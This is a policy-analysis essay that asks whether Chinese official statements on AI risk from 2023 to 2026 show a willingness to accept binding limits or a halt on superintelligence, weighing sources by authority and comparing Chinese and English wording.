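# Reading Chinese official statements on AI risk as evidence of willingness to accept binding limits

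## Official statements, and the kinds of limit they could support

Since 2023 the Chinese government has warned repeatedly that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and it has called for international governance of AI. Some researchers and campaigners want the leading powers to go further and agree not to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Such an agreement could hardly work without both China and the United States. Do China's statements give reason to expect that it would accept such an agreement if the United States offered one?

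Advocates and opponents of a halt both quote those words. For advocates, a Chinese leader's warning about loss of control is the easiest answer to the objection that China would race ahead while America stood still. Opponents can point to the passages on development that surround the warning and conclude that Beijing wants others to slow down, or wants to look responsible. There is already a similar disagreement about China's views on AI safety in general. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, disputes this and holds that the Party's first priority is political control. Neither claim would settle much about a halt, because a government can worry about a risk, and favour talks about it, without accepting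 any limit on what its own laboratories build.

### Who speaks for China

Official statements come only from organs and office-holders of the Chinese state and the Communist Party, not from scientists or companies, however well connected. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes one researcher, Huang, who hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, and who years later co-wrote a paper on countermeasures against the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Neither position was official. The safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024 was not official either, though China Media Project suspects the Party was involved.

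Analysts have an old method for reading official texts, which Miller, in *Valedictory*, traces to the study of Nazi and then Soviet propaganda. When a regime controls its media and uses them as a tool of policy, a patient reader can infer its purpose from what they publish. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, used the method to rank Chinese sources, giving each statement the weight of the office that issues it. The same stock phrases appear in minor newspapers and government declarations, so a reader can learn little from the phrase alone.

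The most authoritative statements are those of Xi Jinping, who is both general secretary of the Party and president of the state. Formal documents of the Party's Central Committee belong beside them. Godwin and Miller rank speeches, diplomatic protests and press comment but leave out such documents, which belong at this level because of the Party's power. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the 2018 reorganisation as a significant shift of authority from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the Party. That is why a single line in the July 2024 decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum, calling for a system to supervise AI safety, drew so much attention. An analyst told China Media Project that it was the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level document.

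The premier and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee come next, then ordinary Politburo members and vice-premiers, then ministers. The premier's State Council also steers through written directives, which Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, compare to a nervous system running from the centre to local governments. Some of these directives are called "opinions", but Beijing expects compliance with them, according to OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*. Directives with high authority can also promote AI rather than urge caution, as in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which pushes faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry from 2025 to 2035.

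A leader's remark can be given full weight as evidence once Chinese state media publish it, because officials have then vetted the wording. Remarks reported only by foreign media need more care, as do readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. In September 2026, for example, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) bases this on an American fact sheet, so it is evidence of what American officials heard or wanted to hear.

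The foreign ministry has its own hierarchy of statements. Those in the name of the whole government rank highest, followed by ministry statements, spokesperson's statements, and answers at the daily press briefing. The published rankings do not include the ministry's position papers, which are long texts that set out China's position for the United Nations and other audiences. Because these papers carry the ministry's name, they probably rank level with its formal statements, or higher when Xi himself has launched the proposal.

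Other ministries and regulators write rules that companies must obey, but these texts carry little authority on what China would sign abroad. Technical bodies can be blunter than diplomats. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern over loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, written by China's most influential AI standards body. (The index zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* lists a version 3.0 from September 2026.) It is useful to check which higher-level text a document cites as its basis. For example, the plan for AI in manufacturing translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the State Council's "AI+" opinions. If a committee's warning cites no such text, it may reflect only the committee's view.

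A chair's statement is issued by the host at the end of a conference. When China hosts, the statement shows what Chinese officials were content to publish, but it normally doesn't need guests' signatures and does not commit anyone, including the host.

The media come last, and most misreadings start there. According to Godwin and Miller, only *People's Daily* is authoritative on international disputes, and only in its editorials and "commentator" articles, which represent the Central Committee. Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, adds an intermediate category for articles under pen names such as "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of the centre". He later gave them less weight, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Commentary by the news agency Xinhua is official but low-level, unless Xinhua marks it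 as authorised. Godwin and Miller's rule also excludes *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper. *Global Times* is a commercial tabloid that belongs to the publishers of *People's Daily* but does not speak for them. When its then editor, Hu Xijin, threatened Australia, RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) judged the threats extremely unlikely to be an authoritative signal, partly because no other Chinese outlet or government body had amplified them. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that such pieces still show domestic pressure on the government and the limits of permitted debate.

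Swaine's own material shows how far a careless count can mislead. After the Obama administration announced its "pivot" to Asia in 2011, he found about a hundred non-authoritative pieces in party, military and government media and only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative ones. The authoritative remarks were muted, at times conciliatory, and nearly all were answers to journalists' questions. The rest were much harsher, so anyone who went by volume would have concluded that Beijing was furious.

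The method has a decent record, but Godwin and Miller tested it on military crises. Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, its protests climbed from local officials in July 1978 to the foreign ministry in the autumn and to a government statement on the day of the attack, with *People's Daily* editorials along the way. In 1999 Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", and Beijing's warnings grew sharper than in any other crisis since the Cold War. Then they stopped, and no attack followed. A statement's rank was a better guide to how seriously the leadership took an issue than to what it would do. That gap could be wider with AI, because Beijing would have to impose a limit on itself, whereas it can carry out a threat against someone else on its own.

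### Six steps from concern to a halt

Alongside the rank of the speaker, then, a reader needs to know how much the words would commit China to. The possible commitments form a ladder:

1. Acknowledging risk. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) refers to AI's "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".
2. Dialogue. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents, although Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would count as one.
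3. Voluntary norms. The same 2023 initiative asks developers to keep AI under human control, and attaches no legal duty.
4. Binding limits on use. Companies may not launch a model in China until they have filed it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator; a treaty against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch would be an international case.
5. Binding limits on development. A law or treaty might forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
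6. A verified halt. China and the United States would both stop at an agreed ceiling, and each would be able to check that the other had.

Concern about risk is only a first step toward accepting limits, and support for governance can mean as little as dialogue and voluntary norms. A state gives up freedom of action only when it accepts a binding limit. A binding limit on use would still let it build any system and keep it in the laboratory, so the question for superintelligence is whether a state would accept binding limits on development as well as use.

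A verified halt would require a great deal from any state. Negotiators would first need a ceiling that outsiders can measure. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but developers keep learning to get more out of the same chips, so a ceiling on computing power would have to fall over time, and somebody would need the authority to lower it. The government would then have to enforce the ceiling on its companies, universities, military and intelligence services. It would have to let a rival see enough of its data centres and chip stocks to be satisfied, which is uncomfortable for any great power, and more so for one that treats much of this information as secret. It would also have to forgo economic and military gains for as long as the halt lasted, trusting inspectors to catch any cheating state before it got far ahead. Third countries would need monitoring too, since a halt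 between two powers would achieve little if developers could move elsewhere.

By comparison, the filing rule for models requires a regulator and a law, both of which China has, but no foreign inspector. A statement that suggested willingness to accept a halt would therefore have to address at least some of the harder requirements: a ceiling, outside inspection, and a ban that covers China's own laboratories. General calls for governance, such as those the Ministry of Foreign Affairs made in 2023, address none of them.

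### Two words that do not translate cleanly

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so every English translation has to choose between them. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system. For example, an AI that its operators can no longer stop is a safety problem, while theft of the model is a security problem. English readers saw a change of mission when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but Zhao points out that Chinese technical writers have long used one word for both concepts.

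The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators' choices can mislead in either direction. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper uses "security" in a passage that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where an English author would more likely have written "safety". Using "safety" where the text means "security" does more damage here, because *anquan* also covers the political security of the regime. China Media Project examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". English readers may therefore take "AI safety" in a Chinese text to refer to machines escaping human control when the text is about censorship.

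Not every mention of *anquan* is a euphemism. Sheehan and Singer found that the same framework covers both loss of control and the Party's focus on information content. The meaning depends on the surrounding words. An official who speaks of humans losing the ability to direct or stop a system means safety in the English sense, but one who goes on to ideology or social stability does not. When officials say only *anquan*, as they often do, readers cannot tell which meaning they intend.

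"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) raises a different difficulty because it doesn't specify who has control. It can mean that people can correct and switch off the system, or that the state can direct what the system does and what it tells its users. In Chinese industrial policy, the word also appears in the stock phrase *zizhu kekong*, "self-reliant and controllable", which describes technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. In its 2023 text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called in one place for "controllable" AI and in another for AI "under human control". The longer phrase is much better evidence of concern about loss of control. Even so, a government can want AI under human control and still intend to build the most powerful AI in the world, if it believes its engineers can manage both.

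### Three readings

The statements can be read in three ways. Chinese leaders may mean their warnings and be willing to accept binding limits if the United States does too. They may be courting developing countries by promising them a voice in the rules and a share of the technology. Or the statements may be empty, since China gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them.

These readings can overlap. A government may want votes at the United Nations and also fear the technology it is building. It may be sincere about voluntary norms but not mean its favorable statements about anything stricter. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement, which a supporter of any of the three readings could accept. Different offices in Beijing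 may also have different motives. A standards committee can worry about loss of control while the foreign ministry seeks diplomatic support.

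## What the 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan and the 2026 Shanghai statement say

The Chinese government has made most of its international proposals on AI in three texts: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and the Chair's Statement of the World AI Conference in July 2026. None has legal force. The lines that matter most for a halt, on human control and on prudence, are short, and their meaning depends on the surrounding clauses and on who is supposed to act. The Chinese and English versions also differ in places, sometimes enough to change the meaning.

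### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, and the foreign ministry published the text. That makes it the most authoritative of the three. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) then asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (A/78/565). Circulation publicised the initiative but added no commitment, since a circulated letter needs no vote and Zhang enclosed the text only "for your reference". He filed it under five agenda items, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, but his letter draws no parallel with that treaty. China (2025) submitted the text to a UN panel on science and technology two years later.

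The initiative consists of a preamble and eleven proposals, which the English version introduces with "we would like to suggest the following". Under the fifth proposal, in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "R&D entities" should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same sentence includes requests for accurate data and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace, so the context is good engineering practice rather than catastrophic risk. The translator added "should"; the Chinese text has only a bare verb there. The ministry also did not treat the line on human control as central. On launch day its spokesperson listed the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and left out human control. On control, the list had only the vaguer aim of making AI "secure,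 reliable, controllable and equitable".

Under another clause, all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using military AI. This covers China as a major country, but a breach would be hard to prove because the standard is an attitude.

The fourth proposal states in Chinese that all countries have (都有) equal rights to develop and use AI, a stronger claim than the English "should have". An equal right to develop AI doesn't strictly rule out a halt, because a ceiling could apply to every country. But a ceiling near today's frontier would let the leading countries keep what they had already built, while the countries behind them would give up an option they had never used. The proposal also calls for open-source AI in English, but the Chinese verb is the milder "encourage" (鼓励).

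The firmest verb in the initiative is "oppose" (反对), which it uses four times, against disinformation and interference, exclusive groups, supply-chain barriers and data theft. It never uses the verb against building systems that people might fail to control. In Chinese, the initiative opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain, but the English version omits the adverb both times. A deal between Washington and Beijing that kept third countries below a ceiling could therefore fall under China's own objection to exclusive groups as worded in English, while the Chinese wording could let Beijing reply that the deal was not malicious.

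The English version also omits a phrase under which suppliers of AI to other countries accept the jurisdiction of the host country's law (接受他国法律管辖), and keeps only the request to obey that law. The omitted phrase is one of the few places where the initiative would put Chinese companies under another country's authority.

The last proposal supports "discussions" at the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". Such an institution might set limits, but China had endorsed only discussing it. The ninth proposal also calls for consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences in national policy, terms under which any single state could refuse to agree.

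### The 2025 action plan

It is less clear whose views the action plan states. According to the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published it on 26 July. The text uses "we" throughout without identifying the group. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, an opinion piece for *China Daily*, called it "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the plan names no partners. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, treats it as China's own plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced a few days after the White House released one for America. ANSI is probably right. Within the week, China's ambassador had asked the UN to circulate this text too. Fu (2025), in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, presented it as follow-up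 to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. The plan therefore has less authority than the initiative but much more than an ordinary conference paper.

Most of the 2025 action plan's thirteen points are about building more AI. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration". Point 4 calls for faster construction of the data centres and computing power that a ceiling would limit. Only point 10 is mainly about safety, and its wording is weak. It asks governments and others to "explore" tiered management, "promote" the sharing of information and "explore" ways of tracing AI services. The English version puts "we need to" before almost every request, which makes the point sound more urgent than it does in Chinese.

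The plan omits the sentence on human control in both languages and has only the principle of "safety and controllability" (安全可控). China resubmitted the 2023 text that November, which counts against reading the omission as a loss of interest in human control. Earlier conference texts had also been looser on this point. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from the previous year's conference, mentions only "human decision-making and supervision", as the basis for using AI to prevent AI risks.

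The plan's official English translation differs from the Chinese in at least two places. The English calls AI "an international public good", but the Chinese says it "can also be" one (也可以是), as Sinocism's independent translation puts it. The official English wording makes it harder to justify withholding AI from anyone. In point 10, the English refers to information on "AI safety risks and threats", while the Chinese refers to sharing "threat information" (威胁信息), a phrase common in cybersecurity. Readers looking for concern about loss of control will therefore find more of it in the English than the Chinese supports.

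### The 2026 chair's statement

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the Chinese text of the chair's statement, is time-stamped 13:44 on the first day, a few hours after the opening ceremony. The English notice, Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), followed in under two hours. The text already reported what the conference had "noted", "recognized" and "stressed". It was plainly written beforehand, so the four days of discussion could not have shaped it.

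The statement names no chair and carries no signatures. It is still an official text, because five central government bodies, including the foreign ministry, organised the conference with the Shanghai government (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But no office took responsibility for the wording. At the ministry's briefing that day, Lin Jian said only that a statement "has been released" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). Foreign media can easily present such a text as a consensus. *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (2026), from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, attributes the statement's contents to "participants" and "delegates". People from more than a hundred countries and organisations attended, but nothing shows that they endorsed the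 statement.

Four of the statement's fifteen points (7 to 10) concern security risks, compared with one of thirteen the year before. Point 7 brings back the 2023 phrase on human control, word for word in Chinese (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), but no longer addresses it to developers. The phrase now follows a list of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, which are mostly the work of governments. This is a small move toward control through regulation. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* quotes Xi using almost the same sentence in his speech that morning, so this point has more authority than the rest of the statement.

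The official translators translated *anquan* as "safety" in the 2025 point on risk but as "security" in point 7. Anyone comparing the English versions would see a change of subject that is not in the Chinese.

Points 9 and 10 are newer. The English text of point 9 says AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, "must" have defined authority and boundaries, but the Chinese text uses the weaker "should" (应当). Point 10 calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale", in the same sentence as combating terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

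### Whether point 8 is a limit

Point 8 is the closest any of the three texts comes to calling for restraint in AI development. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the full English version, begins the point with threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It then says the world's leading AI companies should "advance R&D with prudence" and "equip large language models with necessary guardrails". The Chinese is slightly broader, referring to "large models" (大模型) instead of large language models, and here it also contains the word "should".

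Point 8 is not binding, and it would forbid almost nothing even if a government copied it word for word into a statute. Its verb is "advance" (推进), so companies could carry on as long as they did so prudently. No capability would be off limits, and no regulator would decide which guardrails were "necessary". A company could train the most powerful model in the world, add filters, release it carefully and claim full compliance. The Chinese verb for the guardrails (加装) means to fit something extra, which suggests they are added to a model that already exists.

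It is also unclear which companies the drafters meant by "leading". The Straits Times quotes an analyst who said the United States had a clear lead in frontier computing, so the term could refer mostly to American companies. But it also reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released a model that morning that could reportedly rival some of the best American systems. If Chinese officials count Moonshot among the leaders, they were asking their own industry, as well as its competitors, to take care.

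Point 8 is new in asking for prudence in the research and development of frontier models in general, not only in their deployment. The 2023 initiative asked for prudence only with military AI. Officials who wanted to keep development out of the discussion could have written only "deploy with prudence". The request is voluntary, but it covers the same activity that a binding limit on development would regulate, which is modest evidence that Beijing will at least discuss the subject.

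In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, however, Yao (2026) interprets the statement's guardrails as part of a balance between risk and innovation, and adds that governance cannot bind innovation "with fixed, unchanging rules". A ceiling on computing power would be close to the kind of rule he rejects. Yao is a scholar at Fudan University, not an official, but Xinhua published the article.

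### The clauses on the ladder

The table sorts the main clauses by the six steps from acknowledging risk to a verified halt. The verbs come from the official English text unless marked otherwise.

| Clause | Text | Addressee | Operative verb | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings unpredictable or unprecedented risks | 2023, 2025 | None | "bring" | 1 |
| UN talks on an institution to govern AI | 2023 | States | "support discussions" | 2 |
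| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | 2025, 2026 | States | "support" | 2 |
| International crisis management and emergency response | 2026, point 10 | "We" | "establish" | 2 |
| Management of AI by risk tier | All three | "We" | "carry out" (2023), "explore" (2025, 2026) | 3 |
| Prudence with military AI | 2023 | All countries, especially major ones | "should" | 3 |
| AI always under human control | 2023, 2026 | Developers (2023), "we" (2026) | "ensure" | 3 |
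| Prudent R&D and guardrails | 2026, point 8 | Leading AI companies | "should" | 3 |
| Boundaries for AI agents | 2026, point 9 | Not stated | "must" (Chinese: "should") | 3 |
| Obeying the host country's law | 2023 | Suppliers of AI abroad | "should" | 3 |
| Equal rights to develop AI | 2023, 2026 | All countries | "should have" (2023), "ensure" (2026) | None |
| Open-source AI | All three | "We" | "call for" (2023), "need to" (2025), "encourage" (2026) | None |
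| No exclusive groups or supply-chain barriers | 2023 | Not stated | "oppose" | None |

No clause reaches step 4. The clause on host-country law comes closest because those laws are binding, but the initiative adds no duty of its own. The clauses in the last three rows are not placed on the ladder because they protect or promote development.

The full texts, in both Chinese and English, set no threshold for capability or computing power. Management by risk tier could lead to one, but no text defines a tier or specifies what would happen to systems in the highest. None of the texts mentions suspending, stopping or prohibiting the development of any AI system. None mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, or refers to loss of control by name.

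None of the three documents places a duty on China in particular. The initiative and the action plan mention China only in their headings, and the 2026 statement names it only as the host and as Xi's country. Any duties apply to China only as one of "all countries" or as part of "we".

Verification is missing too. The initiative calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" but does not say who would do the reviewing. The action plan encourages platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. These could be useful groundwork, since states would have to agree on how to test a model. But the plan offers them as help for developing countries, and a state that accepts another's assessment does not carry out its own inspection.

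These gaps do not show that Beijing would refuse a ceiling. A government ready to discuss one with Washington might well keep it out of a text for a hundred delegations. But the three texts do not support steps 5 or 6, because their drafters left out what those steps require.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

All three texts call for balancing development and security, respecting national differences and giving the UN a central role. Chinese officials stress this continuity. In *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, who holds that post, presented the conference as part of carrying out the initiative and the action plan. Equal rights, which the action plan does not mention, return in point 11 of the 2026 statement.

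The complaint about exclusive groups does not appear in the 2025 action plan or the 2026 statement. Neither text contains the word "oppose", and the 2026 statement calls instead for stable supply chains and fair competition. Xi still opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI in his speech the same day, so the grievance remained even though the conference texts had become more polite.

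Support for open source became more guarded. In 2023 the ministry wanted AI technologies open to the public without further conditions. The action plan added safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the 2026 statement calls for open source "in a responsible manner", with respect for intellectual property and for companies that choose not to release their work as open source. This caution helps a little with any future limit, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

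The drafters also became more specific about the technology. The initiative discussed AI only in general, while the later texts mention frontier models, agents and power grids. But the drafters asked less of governments. The initiative called on them to "carry out" management by risk tier, while both later texts called on them only to "explore" it (探索). The 2023 and 2025 texts include a system for testing AI risks, but the 2026 statement does not. Both later texts omit the initiative's request for prudence with military AI, the only request that singled out major powers.

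China retreated most on institutions. In 2023 it supported discussions on a body that would govern AI. The later texts instead support a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue among governments, neither of which could impose limits on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs would not make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The 2026 statement announces a new intergovernmental organisation, WAICO, but WAICO's stated aim is to help developing countries accelerate their AI development.

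## What Chinese leaders have said about brakes and human control

On 21 January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that, with AI, one cannot press the accelerator confidently without control of the brakes. Ding sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, in the tier just below Xi Jinping. Bela, Chen and colleagues point out in *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box* that he was also the first senior Chinese leader to address foreign worries about China's economy and foreign policy since Donald Trump returned to office the day before.

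Ding made the remark about brakes after his prepared address, when Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, asked how AI and other technologies could better serve humanity. Going by the Chinese account of the question, Schwab had not asked about danger, so Ding chose to raise it. In the address itself, *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), he presented AI as an opportunity to seize and spoke of a widening AI gap between rich and poor countries. He named climate change, food security and energy security as global challenges, but not AI.

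In the official English readout, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding says a driver on an expressway "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" unless he was sure of the brake. In Cao's (2025) *China Daily* report, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, Ding speaks of "control over the brakes system", and the version on the website Geopolitechs is similar. A brake that works differs slightly from a brake that somebody controls, but these are all translations, and the difference is too small to support a conclusion. The translations differ more in the sentence before the driving comparison. In the readout, China "strives to keep innovation from going astray". In Geopolitechs' version, it ensures the "right degree" of innovation, which sounds a little more like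 a limit on the amount of innovation.

Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) reports the same answer and keeps the line about balancing development and security, but omits the brakes metaphor. Its editors evidently did not think the metaphor was the main point.

### A reason to slow down, or a way to go faster

A supporter of a halt will take Ding's metaphor as a reason to slow down, because nobody has reliable brakes for superintelligence. But good brakes also let people drive fast, so Ding could also have meant to explain how China intends to develop AI faster.

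Ding's full answer mostly supports the idea that brakes make speed possible. Right after the image, he listed what China wants from AI: economic transition, modernisation and a better life for its 1.4 billion people. He then said that China already had robust regulatory systems and was confident that it could manage the technology. In his analogy, that means the driver can accelerate. The image also doesn't include a limit on how fast AI develops or an agreement with other countries to set one. Ding wanted the ability to stop, which falls well short of a decision to stop, though a government could hardly carry out such a decision without that ability.

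Parts of Ding's answer partly fit a wish to slow down. He said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", and he called disorderly competition a "gray rhino", which Cao explains as a visible but ignored risk. He also wanted the UN to take a central role in writing "strong and effective rules", and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity. This goes further than the 2023 initiative, which supported only "discussions" on an institution. The nuclear precedent could imply strict limits, since it includes treaties and inspectors. But the readout has "nuclear safety" where Geopolitechs has nuclear "security", so Ding probably used *anquan*, which can mean either. No version mentions arms control. Strong rules could also apply only to how countries use AI.

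Ding's remarks also had a diplomatic purpose. According to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), the unspoken message was that China differs from the US on AI policy. That is plausible given the date, and it would explain why Ding added that China would not blindly follow others.

### What Xi told the Politburo

Three months later, on 25 April 2025, Xi spoke about AI at a Politburo study session, where an outside expert lectures the Party's top officials and Xi then gives a speech. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* notes that the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. The Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI, in October 2018. Only Xinhua's summary of the speech is public, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025)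 translates that summary in full.

Most of the summary is about Xi's aim for China to "win superiority" in AI. He wanted the country to concentrate its efforts on advanced chips and basic software, build more computing infrastructure, and use tax policy, government procurement and education to support this work. Risk comes up in the fifth of the six paragraphs on his speech, where he called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

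CSET's translation uses "unprecedented" for both the opportunities and the risks. In the Chinese text, reprinted in Guiyang Evening News (2025), Xi describes the opportunities as 前所未有 (never existing before) and the risks as 前所未遇 (never encountered before). His wording suggests that the risks are unfamiliar but doesn't indicate how large they are.

The word "controllable" also appears twice, once in the stock phrase for self-reliance (自主可控), applied to chips and software, and once in "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), which ends the paragraph on risk. Neither human control nor loss of control appears in the summary. Even so, Xi was telling the people who run China to write rules faster, and they have more reason to act on his instruction than on an unsigned conference statement.

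### Human control in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang was more explicit about human control when he opened the World AI Conference before an international audience on 26 July 2025. He said that however technology changed, it must remain "a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans" (Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*, 2025). The risks he named were milder, and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) lists them as machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. Li stated human control as a principle but did not describe how people might lose it.

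He proposed a global framework of rules, a new international organisation, joint research and more open-source technology. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). That warning is about too few people having AI, which a ceiling on development would not address.

Li may have gone further in Dalian in June 2026. According to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), he warned that humanity could risk "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. But the OECD page is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of his exact words.

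Xi's keynote in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is much better documented, because the Chinese state published the full text in Chinese and English. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General among the other speakers. One of the four "observations" in Xi's speech (*Full text*, 2026) was about risk. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others.

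*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) interprets that sentence as an objection to American curbs on sharing technology. The objection matters for a halt because negotiators would probably want to enforce one through chip controls. Xi accepted that AI poses a common danger but denied that one country may cite its own security to withhold the technology from others. A ceiling with equal limits and equal inspection for all countries could be consistent with both points, but not one that Washington policed through its own export controls.

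Chinese outlets did not always report the objection about national security and the phrase on human control together. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a *Global Times* report, joined them in one sentence. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) quotes the objection but omits the phrase on human control.

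Near the end of the speech Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, knows of no earlier case of him using the term specifically about AI. She also noticed that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she found it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign researchers' concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", since leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it only out of duty. She connects the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, where a country that wants to lead has to show that it takes international concerns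 seriously. If she is right, China's leaders could have changed their language without becoming more willing to accept limits.

The line on loss of control reads less like a call for restraint in Chinese than in the official English. In the bilingual version of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) uses the construction 越是…越要 ("the more … the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control. The English loses this link between speed and safeguards. Xi wanted safeguards to keep up with AI but did not suggest that AI development should wait for them.

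Xi also compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), the legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. This is very close to Ding's car, and it leaves less room for doubt because Xi said outright that he wanted speed. In the English version, the sentence leading up to the horse begins with China laying "great emphasis on safety and security", but in Chinese Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). Quoting only the English makes him sound more cautious than he was.

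The foreign ministry's readout omits the reference to the horse and the line on loss of control, but keeps "always under human control". The omission doesn't make the full text weaker evidence, but it suggests that human control has become the standard diplomatic phrase while loss of control has not, at least so far.

### Party audiences and foreign audiences

If the warnings were meant only for foreigners, they should be weaker or absent when Xi speaks to the Party. His April 2025 speech to the Politburo and July 2026 keynote allow a fairly direct comparison.

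| Subject | To the Politburo | To foreign leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Win superiority" in AI | "Shared prosperity and common security" |
| Technology | Self-reliance in chips and software | Open source, collaboration and sharing |
| Safeguards | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | The same |
| Control | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | The same phrase in Chinese, plus human control and loss of control |
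| Cooperation | Help for the Global South, an early global framework | The same, plus opposition to overstretching national security |

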